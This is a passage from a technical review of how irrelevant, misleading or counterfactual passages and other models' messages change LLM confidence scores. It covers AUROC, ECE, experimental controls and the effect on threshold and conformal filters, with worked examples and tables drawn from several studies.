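A filter that empties 60% of its outputs and gets 75% of the others right therefore scores 90%. For this reason, Chen and colleagues report $r$ and $q$ separately. They also check whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. When they restrict that check to outputs that were sufficient before filtering, any failure comes from the filter, not the model that wrote the answer.

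An experimenter can measure flip rate without knowing the right verdicts, by comparing two verdicts on each case and counting the disagreements. But to tell whether the flips did any harm, someone has to label each case with the right verdict. A harmful flip turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the opposite (She and colleagues call them negative and positive). If 6% of verdicts flip harmfully and 4% helpfully, the flip rate is 10% but accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points.

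Every flip is either harmful or helpful when there are only two possible verdicts, but with three or more, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which is neither. Scores can also change a lot without causing a flip. For example, if the threshold is 0.64, an answer whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.65 still passes.

### One shift that a new threshold repairs and one that it cannot

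In this example, a filter accepts answers that score 0.64 or above. It receives ten answers, six correct and four wrong, first with their original scores and then after two different changes in context.

| Context | Scores of correct answers | Scores of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80, 0.76, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 |
| All scores rise by 0.15 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.89, 0.85, 0.81, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 |
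| One wrong answer rises to 0.78 | 0.80, 0.76, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.50 | 0.78, 0.60, 0.35, 0.30 |

Originally, the filter accepts five correct answers and no wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher score in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. In the remaining pair, the correct answer scores 0.50 and the wrong one 0.60.

When every score rises by 0.15, the filter accepts seven answers, one of them wrong. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC is still 23/24. Raising the threshold by the same 0.15, to 0.79, restores the original result of five correct answers and no wrong ones.

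If the only change is that the wrong answer at 0.45 rises to 0.78, the filter accepts six answers, one of them wrong. That answer now outscores five of the six correct ones, and AUROC falls to 18/24, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.79 would block it but leave only the correct answer at 0.80, so no threshold lets the filter keep the five correct answers it originally accepted and still reject the wrong one.

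| | Original | All scores rise | One wrong answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at 0.64 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong among accepted | 0 | 1 (14%) | 1 (17%) |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Most correct answers kept with no errors | 5 | 5 | 1 |

An experimenter who reported only the error rates at the old threshold, 14% in one case and 17% in the other, could not tell that a new threshold fixes only the first case.

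ECE is even less helpful, because it is lowest, and so looks best, in the case that no threshold can fix. The three correct answers between 0.70 and 0.79 had an average score of 0.73, which was too low given that all three were correct. When the wrong answer moves into their bin, accuracy there drops to 75%, almost exactly the bin's average score. Ten answers are too few for a reliable ECE, and when all scores rise, even the direction of the change depends on which bin includes a score that falls on a boundary. But ECE can improve in the same misleading way in a large sample whenever a model starts out underconfident.

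AUROC also has a weakness, because it gives every pair of answers the same weight. If the wrong answer had risen only to 0.63, it would have overtaken the correct answer at 0.50 and lowered AUROC to 22/24, but the filter would have accepted the same five answers. A drop in AUROC is therefore a reason to look at the errors near the threshold, but it does not by itself show that there are more of them.

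### The controls a sound test needs

A misleading passage also makes the input longer, and length alone may reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance fell even when the added tokens were blank space or were masked so that the model could not attend to them.

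In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that masked text is a poor substitute for neutral text. In one test, a small Qwen model had to find a four-digit code in a context of 32,000 tokens. It was right 96% to 99% of the time when the rest of the context was readable neutral text, such as random words, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the same text was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between token positions, which would not have occurred in the model's training.

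Blank space lowered accuracy even more on multiple-choice exam questions at 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with readable neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with blank space. The models were small, and the tests measured accuracy and the probability of the right answer, so they do not establish how length affects confidence scores. They still give good reason to use ordinary readable text as the control, matched to the misleading passage in length and position.

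The control text also needs checking for accidental conflicts with the right answer. In another condition, Liu filled the context with statements in the same format as the evidence, each giving a code for a randomly chosen noun. Some happened to give a different code for the noun in the question. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when there was no such conflict and 25% to 52% of the time when there was at least one. A control text that contains one conflicting answer could therefore hide most of the effect the experimenter is trying to measure.

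Real documents are harder to match than synthetic statements. Luo and colleagues match them by using each question's related documents as the random documents for other questions, so both groups have the same sources and nearly the same length. Related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than random ones did when two were added, and by 4.1 points more when four were added. The difference was statistically significant when they pooled the two-document and four-document results. With Gemini 3.5 Flash and four documents, the related ones did slightly less harm than the random ones, so the effect is small and may not hold for every model.

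A test should also report accuracy alongside confidence, because a change in confidence may be justified. If added passages raise a model's average confidence from 70% to 80% and its accuracy from 60% to 80%, the model has become better calibrated. If accuracy stays at 60%, the model has become more overconfident. *Reasoning Shift* compares stated confidence between contexts without calibrating it, so its comparison can show that confidence changed but not whether the new level was justified. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy together with coverage and the average number of options in the prediction set, so readers can see whether a system has become more certain without becoming more accurate.

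The last control is to report results at both the fixed threshold and a re-tuned one. The fixed threshold shows how the filter performs when its operator does not know that the context has changed. The re-tuned threshold shows how much of the lost performance re-tuning can recover, provided that the experimenter tunes it on examples outside the test set. Both results should include the share of outputs accepted, because the re-tuned filter in the example above accepts no wrong answers in either case but accepts five answers in one case and a single answer in the other.

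Hu and Su recalibrate on questions that the models answered after reading the invented conversations. Chen and colleagues add distractor claims to the calibration outputs as well as the test outputs. They keep the test rate at 25% and try calibration rates of 10%, 25% and 50%, because a real operator would have to guess the rate. Calibrating at the test rate gives a best case, since it assumes the operator already has labelled examples of the disturbance and knows how common it will be.

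## What do irrelevant and misleading passages do to confidence scores?

A passage that supports a wrong answer usually lowers a model's accuracy a lot but its confidence very little. The effect of irrelevant text is less settled. It made models look much more certain in some experiments and less certain in others, partly because the experimenters used different confidence scores and partly because some changed the instructions along with the text.

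### A random document and the agreement between samples

Soudani and colleagues measured seven uncertainty scores with and without a random document before the question. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two model families from 2023. They used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions (things people typed into Google), 3,000 from TriviaQA, and 3,000 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. For each question, they computed the scores from ten sampled answers and treated the model's most likely answer as its reply.

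On PopQA the random document lowered all seven scores for both models, so both looked more certain. Mistral's semantic entropy fell from 5.66 to 3.73, and its degree-based score, which is one minus the average similarity between samples, fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Llama 2 moved less, from 4.86 to 4.37 and from 0.52 to 0.32. (These entropies can exceed $\ln 10$ because the version used here averages the negative log-probabilities of the groups of answers and does not weight each group by its share.)

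Mistral's degree-based uncertainty score was 0.03 with a gold passage and 0.05 with a random document, so a filter using this score would have passed its answers almost as readily with the random document as with the gold passage. The effect depended on the questions, with the score falling from 0.37 to 0.16 on Natural Questions but only from 0.20 to 0.18 on TriviaQA.

Adding a document also changed the instructions. The prompt with a document included the instruction that the model "MUST respond with an answer" of at most ten tokens, while the prompt without one was only a request to answer the question. Short answers leave less room for variation, and requiring an answer discourages hedging, so part of the fall may come from the instructions. The comparison between random and gold documents avoids this problem because both used the longer prompt.

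Soudani and colleagues also separately examined questions where the model gave exactly the same answer with and without the random document. They propose five conditions for a sound score, one of which is that uncertainty should stay about the same for such answers. Llama 2's average uncertainty on these answers rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of score and question set, often only slightly. Mistral's rose on TriviaQA and PopQA, but six of its seven scores fell on Natural Questions. The averages for semantic entropy on PopQA show how different the two groups of answers are.

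| Model and context | All answers | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no document | 4.86 | 3.90 |
| Llama 2, random document | 4.37 | 4.32 |
| Mistral, no document | 5.66 | 3.98 |
| Mistral, random document | 3.73 | 4.02 |

If both columns cover the same questions, the fall in the overall average entropy must come from answers that changed. Before the document was added, the models were most certain of the answers that would stay the same. Afterwards, Mistral's unchanged answers had a higher entropy than the average for all answers, so its changed answers now looked more certain than its unchanged ones. For Llama 2, the difference in entropy between the two groups almost disappeared.

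This hurts a filter if answers that stay the same when a random document is added are right more often than answers that change. That seems likely, although the averages do not show it. The document would then have raised the confidence scores of wrong answers relative to those of right ones, and moving the threshold would not correct this.

Another of the seven scores, the sum of eigenvalues, gives an idea of how many answers changed. It roughly counts the different meanings among the ten samples and cannot fall below 1. With the random document, Mistral's average on PopQA was 1.08 for all answers and 1.45 for the unchanged ones. If $u$ is the share of unchanged answers, then

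$$1.08 \ge 1.45\,u + 1 \cdot (1-u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \le \frac{0.08}{0.45} \approx 0.18.$$

At least four in five answers therefore changed, if only in wording, and the ten samples behind each changed answer nearly always agreed. If the model were guessing at obscure facts, its samples would be unlikely to agree so often. A stock reply, such as a remark that the document does not contain the answer, would produce this pattern. Confirming that explanation would require reading the answers.

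### Relevant documents also raise certainty in wrong answers

Retrieved documents on the right topic lowered uncertainty too, including when the answer changed from right to wrong. The table gives Llama 2's average degree-based score on PopQA with and without text from Contriever, a standard retriever.

| What happened to the answer | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 0.230 | 0.043 |
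| The same wrong answer both times | 0.228 | 0.073 |
| Wrong, then right | 0.588 | 0.035 |
| Right, then wrong | 0.320 | 0.115 |

Uncertainty fell by almost two thirds for answers that went from right to wrong, when it should have risen. Right answers still had lower uncertainty than wrong ones on average, so some of this drop is a shift common to both, which a stricter uncertainty limit could correct for. The table leaves out questions where the model replaced one wrong answer with another, and there may be many of these on obscure subjects.

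The scores also did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones. With Contriever's documents, four scores had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.64 on PopQA, where 0.5 is chance. Soudani and colleagues found that retrieval often lowered AUROC, except when the document was the gold passage. Retrieval did not always produce false certainty, however. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36, as it should, for answers that Contriever's documents turned from right to wrong.

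### Verbal confidence when true and false passages compete

Liu and colleagues found an average ECE above 0.4 with ordinary retrieval, but ECE varied widely between question sets. It was lowest on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, at 0.17 to 0.27. It reached 0.57 to 0.76 on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts. Average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68.

The controlled comparison adds two passages of one kind to the gold passage and shows how much the results depend on the added passages. It used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. The table averages their results over four question sets and the three possible positions of the gold passage.

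| Context | Llama 3.1 ECE | Llama 3.1 AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | DeepSeek AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two related passages | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two counterfactual passages | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most damage, raising ECE by about 0.4 in both models, while mean stated confidence stayed close to its level with the gold passage alone. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so this rise would mean that accuracy fell by around 40 percentage points.

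Liu and colleagues report in their text that ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model, on Natural Questions and Bamboogle only. Their detailed tables show that these are percentage points, but the increases in the tables are about 34 and 31 points. ECE roughly quadrupled.

Average AUROC fell to about chance. On StrategyQA it fell below chance, to between 0.29 and 0.40 depending on the model and the position of the gold passage. Wrong answers on that dataset usually scored higher than right ones, so raising the threshold would tend to remove right answers first. The yes-or-no format may explain this, because two counterfactual passages on such a question must support the same wrong answer and so outnumber the gold passage. On other questions, they can support different wrong answers.

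With counterfactual passages in the context, Llama 3.1's average AUROC was 0.43 when the gold passage came first and 0.60 when it came last. The DeepSeek model's average changed little, from 0.48 to 0.51. ECE stayed above 0.44 in every position, so putting the gold passage last would not have made either model well calibrated.

Irrelevant passages had a smaller and less certain effect. Mean confidence rose when they were added to the gold passage, although they gave the models no additional reason to be confident. Llama 3.1's AUROC fell on all four question sets. But the DeepSeek model's drop came entirely from Bamboogle, where AUROC fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on position. On the other three sets, its average AUROC changed by less than 0.02.

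The text and tables in Liu and colleagues' paper also disagree on how much irrelevant passages lower AUROC on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. The text reports drops of 8.6% in Llama 3.1 and 15.7% in the DeepSeek model, but the tables imply drops of about 13 points in Llama 3.1 and 10 in the DeepSeek model. The evidence that irrelevant text makes verbal confidence worse at ranking answers is therefore good for one of the two models and weak for the other.

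### A misleading passage on its own

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, studied misleading context without a gold passage to contradict it. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible context that supported a wrong answer. The models then answered each question 15 times with no context, correct context and misleading context. They counted a question as mostly correct if more than 60% of the answers were right and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

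Their opening example is the question of who is president of the United States. Without context, Qwen2.5 7B answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when the model was trained. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave that name, with stronger numerical support than it had given Biden.

The support in question is the logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues treat a high logit as evidence for a token and define the uncertainty at each position from the $K$ highest logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$:

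$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}.$$

This uncertainty score can change even when the token probabilities do not. With three logits of 20, 10 and 6, the uncertainty is 3/39, or 0.077. Adding 20 to each logit lowers it to 3/99, or 0.030, but the three tokens keep the same probabilities relative to one another, because those depend only on the differences between logits. A shift in this score therefore does not prove that the scores used by a token-probability filter would have shifted in the same way.

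The most informative questions are those the models mostly answered correctly without context but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. A useful score would show more uncertainty on these questions. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, the distribution of scores instead narrowed and shifted towards less uncertainty, most of all in Gemma. Fanar 1 9B, a model built mainly for Arabic, showed a similar but smaller change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on Natural Questions, stayed relatively stable. Correct context also lowered uncertainty on questions where it turned wrong answers into right ones, so low uncertainty after reading a passage could accompany either a right or a wrong answer.

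Zhou and colleagues present these shifts as smoothed distributions, which do not show how many errors would pass a given threshold. They also average only the ten least uncertain tokens in each answer, so the score could miss uncertainty about a single crucial name.

The prompt partly explains the errors. It instructed the models to answer only from the supplied sources and to say they did not know if the sources were insufficient. A model that repeats a false passage has followed those instructions, and its confidence may reflect whether the answer matches the source more than whether it is true. The errors still matter to anyone running a filter, because prompts like this are common. Zhou and colleagues adapted theirs from Microsoft's documentation for building systems that answer from supplied sources.

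### When irrelevant text lowers confidence

Nguyen and colleagues found that irrelevant text could make a model less certain. Each time a system retrieved ten documents, they added ten random ones from the same database. Most of their systems used Llama 3.1 8B, and they measured uncertainty by the size of the prediction set. In most systems, accuracy fell and the sets grew on DialFact, where the model checks claims made in conversation, and on LCA, where it matches a description to a code change. The random documents made little difference on ODEX, where the model picks the missing piece of a short program.

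The results without random documents suggest why. The figures below compare the model alone with the simplest retrieval system.

| Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with retrieval | Set size alone | Set size with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 0.21 | 0.76 | 4.64 | 2.46 |
| DialFact | 0.47 | 0.72 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| ODEX | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.66 | 1.69 |

On LCA and DialFact, most of the model's certainty came from the retrieved documents, and random text could make those documents harder to use. On ODEX, the model could already answer most questions without them, so random text had little to interfere with. DialFact is better evidence than LCA because it had 1,000 test questions and LCA had only 82.

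In the condition with an irrelevant database, DialFact questions came with healthcare documents. With RAPTOR, one of the systems tested, accuracy fell from 0.43 without retrieval to 0.34, close to the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three options. The average set grew from 2.55 to 2.69 options, so the confidence scores reflected the drop in accuracy. The prompt in this test also included the model's earlier confidence scores, which may have affected the result.

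Retrieving more documents sometimes made the system more certain. With HyDE, a system that searches using a made-up answer, retrieving 500 documents instead of 10 lowered accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 0.40 to 0.24 and enlarged the sets from 3.69 to 3.83 options. On LCA, the same change shrank the sets from 2.38 to 2.16 options, which indicates more certainty, but accuracy stayed at 0.73.

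Verbal confidence can also separate correct from incorrect answers when the context is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 without the gold passage and found an AUROC of 0.74 when all the passages were irrelevant, compared with 0.68 for the gold passage alone. Related but unhelpful passages gave 0.69. The model's stated confidence was still too far from its actual accuracy, with ECEs of 0.27 and 0.26, but an operator could have partly corrected this by moving the threshold. With counterfactual passages alone, ECE was 0.78 and AUROC was 0.42, so no threshold would have helped much.

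### The option to say "I don't know"

A model that recognises irrelevant context can decline to answer, and then its confidence in a guess no longer matters. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, built a small benchmark to test this, which pairs each of 30 questions with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant context. They ran it on GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1, prompting the models to answer "based solely on" the context. The only faithful reply to an irrelevant context is therefore that the context does not contain the answer.

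A refusal under that prompt shows that the model can recognise a useless passage and follow an instruction, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would score an answer it had to give. Di Scala and colleagues report that their system, CERTA, helps identify uncertain answers, but only four of the 30 questions are factual, and those list "I don't know" among the choices. The others ask about preferences and moral dilemmas or test whether the model agrees too readily with the user. Four factual questions are too few to estimate how often a retrieval system would abstain when it should.

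CERTA's certainty score also comes from outside the answering model. The simpler version measures how similar the question and context are in meaning. The fuller version averages that similarity with those between context and answer and between question and answer. The score should be low for an irrelevant passage, such as one about sourdough retrieved for a question about climate policy. But a counterfactual passage is similar in meaning to both the question and the wrong answer it supports, so it should score about as well as a gold passage.

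### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in at least three ways that could affect the direction of the shift: whether a useful passage is present, whether the model is allowed to abstain, and which score the experimenter records.

| Experiment | Useful passage present | Instruction about answering | Score | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soudani and colleagues, random document | No | Must answer | Entropy and agreement | Higher overall, mostly lower for unchanged answers |
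| Liu and colleagues, irrelevant passages | Yes | Answer with a confidence figure | Verbal | Higher |
| Liu and colleagues, counterfactual passages | Yes | Answer with a confidence figure | Verbal | About level |
| Zhou and colleagues, misleading passage | No | May say it does not know | Logits | Higher in three models, about level in one |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ten random documents | Often | Must pick an option | Option probabilities | Lower on two tasks of three |

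Llama 3.1's verbal confidence ranked answers fairly well with the gold passage alone (0.68) and with irrelevant passages alone (0.74), but poorly with the two together (0.55). One possible reason is that a model without useful passages answers from memory, and its confidence partly reflects how well it remembers the answer, whereas a model with the gold passage gets most questions right but stays confident when it is wrong. This does not explain the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose systems also had useful documents in the context but became less certain. Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents and measured probabilities, while Liu and colleagues added two and asked the model to state its confidence as a number.

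Allowing a model to abstain seems to help only when the context clearly lacks the answer. In the example about the president, Qwen2.5 replied that it did not know when a neutral prompt mentioned the election without naming a winner. The misleading passage named a winner, so it gave the model no cue to abstain.

The same model behaviour can look confident or uncertain depending on the score used. If a model reads an irrelevant document and replies in all ten samples that it cannot tell, semantic entropy is zero, which looks like complete certainty. A verbal score might be 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model rates its confidence in an answer or its confidence that it cannot give one. In a multiple-choice test, the same doubt would spread probability across the options and enlarge the prediction set. A filter therefore has to recognise refusals before it scores anything.

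None of these experiments varies the three factors one at a time while keeping the model and passages the same. They also used small models. The largest model whose scores they compared across contexts has 20 billion parameters, and it was the one that stayed relatively stable under misleading context. But one model is not enough to show that the problem shrinks with size.

### Candidate mechanisms

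Copying from the context would raise token probabilities whether or not the passage is true. If a model recalls a three-token name with a probability of 0.6 per token, the whole name has a probability of 0.22. If the name is in the passage, each token might have a probability of 0.98, and the whole name 0.94. The "Oliver Trump" example fits this explanation, and so does the fall in uncertainty after both correct and misleading passages. But Zhou and colleagues label answers only as right or wrong. A direct test would check whether the wrong answer is the one the passage supports, and whether the score still rises when a model gives a wrong answer that the passage does not mention.

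A random document seldom contains a plausible answer, so copying cannot easily explain why it lowers uncertainty. Narrower sampling can, because any text that steers the ten samples towards the same reply raises the agreement score. Soudani and colleagues measured this narrowing directly on PopQA, where a random document reduced the approximate number of different meanings in Llama 2's samples from 4.25 to 2.28. The prompt changed at the same time, so they did not isolate the cause. Running the longer prompt without a document would show how much of the effect comes from the instructions. When the answer stayed the same, the samples usually became slightly more varied, which is evidence that adding a document does not automatically narrow them.

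Liu and colleagues suggest that verbal confidence may track how firmly the model has settled on an answer rather than how well the evidence supports it. This would explain why confidence stayed level while accuracy collapsed when passages contradicted one another. In their example about the alien's home planet, the model noted that the passages conflicted, chose the one with "the most direct statement", and still gave 80% confidence. However, a model that failed to notice the conflict would produce the same overall pattern. Asking the model to rate an answer that the experimenter had chosen, with the same passages in view, would help to distinguish these explanations.

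Liu and colleagues also propose that a model may become more confident because it has more text, even if the text is irrelevant. The rise in mean confidence with two irrelevant passages supports this idea, but the larger prediction sets with ten random documents suggest that it does not always hold. Random documents may instead make the useful passage harder to find, which would explain why Nguyen and colleagues saw little effect on the task that did not depend on retrieval. Both effects could occur, with the second outweighing the first as the amount of irrelevant text grows. Testing that would require adding irrelevant passages one at a time and recording verbal confidence and option probabilities for the same answers.

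## How many errors get through, and how many correct answers are lost?

A change in confidence scores does harm only if it changes what a filter passes or withholds. Two studies measured this for filters with thresholds calibrated on undisturbed examples. Hu and Su found that the share of answer sets containing the correct option fell from 90% to 74% when messages from other models all asserted the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that distractor claims got through a claim filter more often than its target allowed, but they published those results only as charts, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

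### False claims that pass a claim filter

Chen and colleagues tested their filters on short biographies, competition mathematics problems and Natural Questions. On the biographies, every type of scorer kept only a limited share of the true claims at the higher targets, even without added distractor claims. Giving a language-model scorer the reference text raised that share.

Among outputs that were sufficient to answer the question before filtering, the share that remained sufficient afterward was never lower than the share of all outputs that were sufficient after filtering. The researchers took this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. But the two shares have the same numerator, and the first has the smaller denominator, so it could not have been lower. A first share close to 100% would be better evidence.

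In the main robustness test, only the test outputs contained distractor claims. With Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the share of filtered biographies that contained no false claims fell sharply, to below the target, as the distractor rate rose from 0% to 50%. The pattern was the same with Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 1.7B, and on the other two datasets.

In mathematics, factuality fell quickly even when only 10% of the claims were distractors. Chen and colleagues point out that a small change to a number is enough to make a mathematical claim false. The reference text may also have been less useful for mathematics than for biographies. For a biography, it was the person's Wikipedia page, which often states the fact in question. For a mathematics problem, it was a summary of the necessary background that deliberately left out the solution. A scorer would have to redo the calculation to catch a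 wrong number in the middle of a solution.

Part of the fall occurs because there are more false claims to catch. The last three columns show how often a filtered output would contain no false claims. The calculation assumes that the output had 20 true claims before the distractors replaced some of them, and that each distractor claim had the same independent chance of passing the filter.

| Distractor rate | Distractor claims | 1% of them pass | 5% pass | 20% pass |
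|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| 25% | 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 50% | 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |

At the highest distractor rate, a scorer that stopped 95% of distractor claims would still let at least one through in four out of ten outputs. Factuality could therefore fall sharply with either a good scorer or a poor one. The share of distractor claims that get through would distinguish the two, but the charts for this test show only factuality and the share of true claims kept.

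*On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* compares scorers on the share of false claims that pass the filter, after adding deliberately false claims to the outputs. Entailment models let the fewest through. Language models that could see the reference text kept more of the true claims, and the paper concludes that they are the better scorers overall. An operator who is more concerned about errors than lost content might reasonably choose the entailment model instead.

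The distractor claims should not by themselves make the filter delete more of the remaining true claims. The scorer judges each claim separately, so replacing one claim does not change the other scores, and the threshold still comes from the original calibration set. The filter deletes more true claims when an operator raises the target to compensate for the distractors. In the earlier example with nine calibration outputs, raising the target from 80% to 90% moves the threshold from 0.71 to 0.84. This removes the false claim whose score had risen to 0.78, but also a true claim at 0.80.

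Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off. Very high targets raised factuality again, but the filter then deleted a substantial share of the true claims, even when only 10% of claims were distractors. This suggests that many distractor claims scored as high as true ones, in which case no threshold could have separated them.

### Calibrating on another model's answers

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the same outputs but changed the calibration set. One set had 50 questions with answers from the model under test, and the other had 50 hand-labelled examples that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study. The second set creates a mismatch similar to the one a company would face if it replaced its language model and kept the old threshold.

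With the GPT-4 examples, factuality could fall below the target, especially at higher targets, and in mathematics it fell far below. Some entailment scorers met the target when Qwen3 4B wrote the answers, but they kept few true claims. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote the answers, the entailment scorers also did worse. Their success with Qwen3 therefore seems to come more from a threshold that happened to be too strict than from a general strength of entailment models. These results also appear only as charts.

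The comparison changed both the model that wrote the answers and the source of the labels. People labelled the GPT-4 examples, whereas GPT-5 nano labelled the test claims. In a check on 200 biography claims, GPT-5 nano's labels matched those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students' labels matched each other 73.0% of the time. GPT-5 nano was thus about as consistent as a person, but the label on a single disputed claim can decide whether a whole output counts as free of errors. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of true claims will fail about a quarter of outputs that contain ten claims, all of them true.

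Labeling mistakes do little harm to the guarantee when the same judge labels both sets, because the threshold adjusts to them. When people label one set and a model labels the other, factuality can fall below the target if one is stricter than the other, even if the scores are unaffected. The test does not separate this effect from that of changing the writing model.

At a 90% target, the true success rate of a threshold calibrated on only 50 outputs varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A small shortfall in one of the charts could therefore be due to chance, but a large one, like the fall in mathematics, probably could not.

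### When other models agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives their exact figures for coverage, averaged over three runs, with one threshold for all four models.

| Messages from other models | Coverage at a 90% target | Coverage at a 95% target |
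|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All assert the same wrong option | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Divided | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All assert the correct option | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Coverage fell only when the messages were unanimously wrong, so the presence of a conversation alone does not explain the loss. Giving one of the six speakers a title such as "lab supervisor" changed coverage by less than a point.

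Messages that all supported the correct option still pushed it out of the set in about 4% of cases, but brought it into the set in about 7%. Unanimously wrong messages pushed it out in 19.8% of cases and brought it in in 3.2%.

Surprisingly, divided messages raised coverage as much as correct ones. The shared threshold of 0.000388 may explain this, because a slight drop in a model's confidence in a wrong answer could easily raise the correct answer's probability by that much. Higher coverage here need not mean that the model gave better answers.

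The three runs gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the unanimously wrong messages at the 90% target. They used the same questions and original answers, and differed only in the wording of the messages and the speakers' names. Their agreement shows that these differences had little effect, but not how much the result would vary with other questions.

A broader test with six models and seven types of task addresses that doubt. Coverage in that test fell to 69.8%. Hu and Su measure each loss from the 90% target, but not all the datasets started at 90%, so the last column below shows each dataset's loss from its own starting point.

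| Questions | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong messages | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 84.7% | 11.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 85.5% | 70.7% | 14.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, four reasoning tasks | 90.3% | 65.7% | 24.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 87.7% | 62.3% | 25.4 |

The loss on ARC-Challenge is more than twice the 5.3 points in Hu and Su's own table. The two datasets in the main test had the smallest losses, so the headline figure of 73.9% does not come from unusually vulnerable questions.

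### Which questions lost coverage

Hu and Su also combined the four models into a single system by averaging the models' probabilities for each option. They calibrated this pooled system separately, and its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. The table groups the questions by the probability the pooled system originally gave the correct option. The last column multiplies each group's loss by its share of the questions.

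| Original probability of the correct option | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong messages | Points of overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 13.4% | 23.6% | −1.0 |
| Next tenth | 87.3% | 47.4% | 4.0 |
| Next fifth | 100% | 70.7% | 5.9 |
| Next three tenths | 100% | 84.3% | 4.7 |
| Highest three tenths | 100% | 97.3% | 0.8 |
| All questions | 90.1% | 75.7% | 14.4 |

In the second group, the correct option starts just above the threshold, so a small drop in probability is enough to remove it. The group's coverage almost halved while the overall average stayed near 76%. But the group is small and accounts for only 4.0 of the 14.4 points lost. Most of the loss came from questions where the correct option started well above the threshold.

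Coverage rose in the lowest group because the correct option's median probability was already 0.006 and had little room to fall. The system was already confident in a wrong answer on many of these questions. When the messages reduced that confidence, some of the probability often went to the correct option.

The 47.4% figure is rough. The breakdown comes from one run with 1,200 model-question pairs, or 300 questions if every model answered all of them. A tenth of those is 30 questions, and each random split put about half of them in the test set. Across the splits, the group's coverage had a standard deviation of about 20 points both with and without the messages. The direction of the change is more certain, because coverage in the equivalent group also fell for each of the four models separately, with drops ranging from 10 points for Mistral to 51 for Qwen.

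Pooling offered little protection because all four models read the same messages and made similar mistakes. Hu and Su also found that a system designed to refer uncertain questions to a human sometimes acted on the wrong answer instead.

### Differences between models

Results vary widely between models around the 73.9% average, partly because the models all use the same threshold. The table shows how often each model's answer flipped under unanimously wrong messages, how much the correct option's average probability changed, and how coverage changed at a 90% target.

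| Model | Answers that flipped | Change in probability | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8% | −0.75 | 37.5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | −0.38 | 99.3% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.2% | −0.23 | 68.4% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.2% | −0.15 | 90.6% | 90% |

With the shared threshold, Llama appears unaffected, even though it changed about half of its answers. Llama seldom gives any option a probability near zero, so calibrating it alone produces a threshold of 0.0126, more than 30 times the shared one. The correct option could therefore lose most of its probability and still pass the shared threshold. With its own threshold, Llama's coverage fell to 72%.

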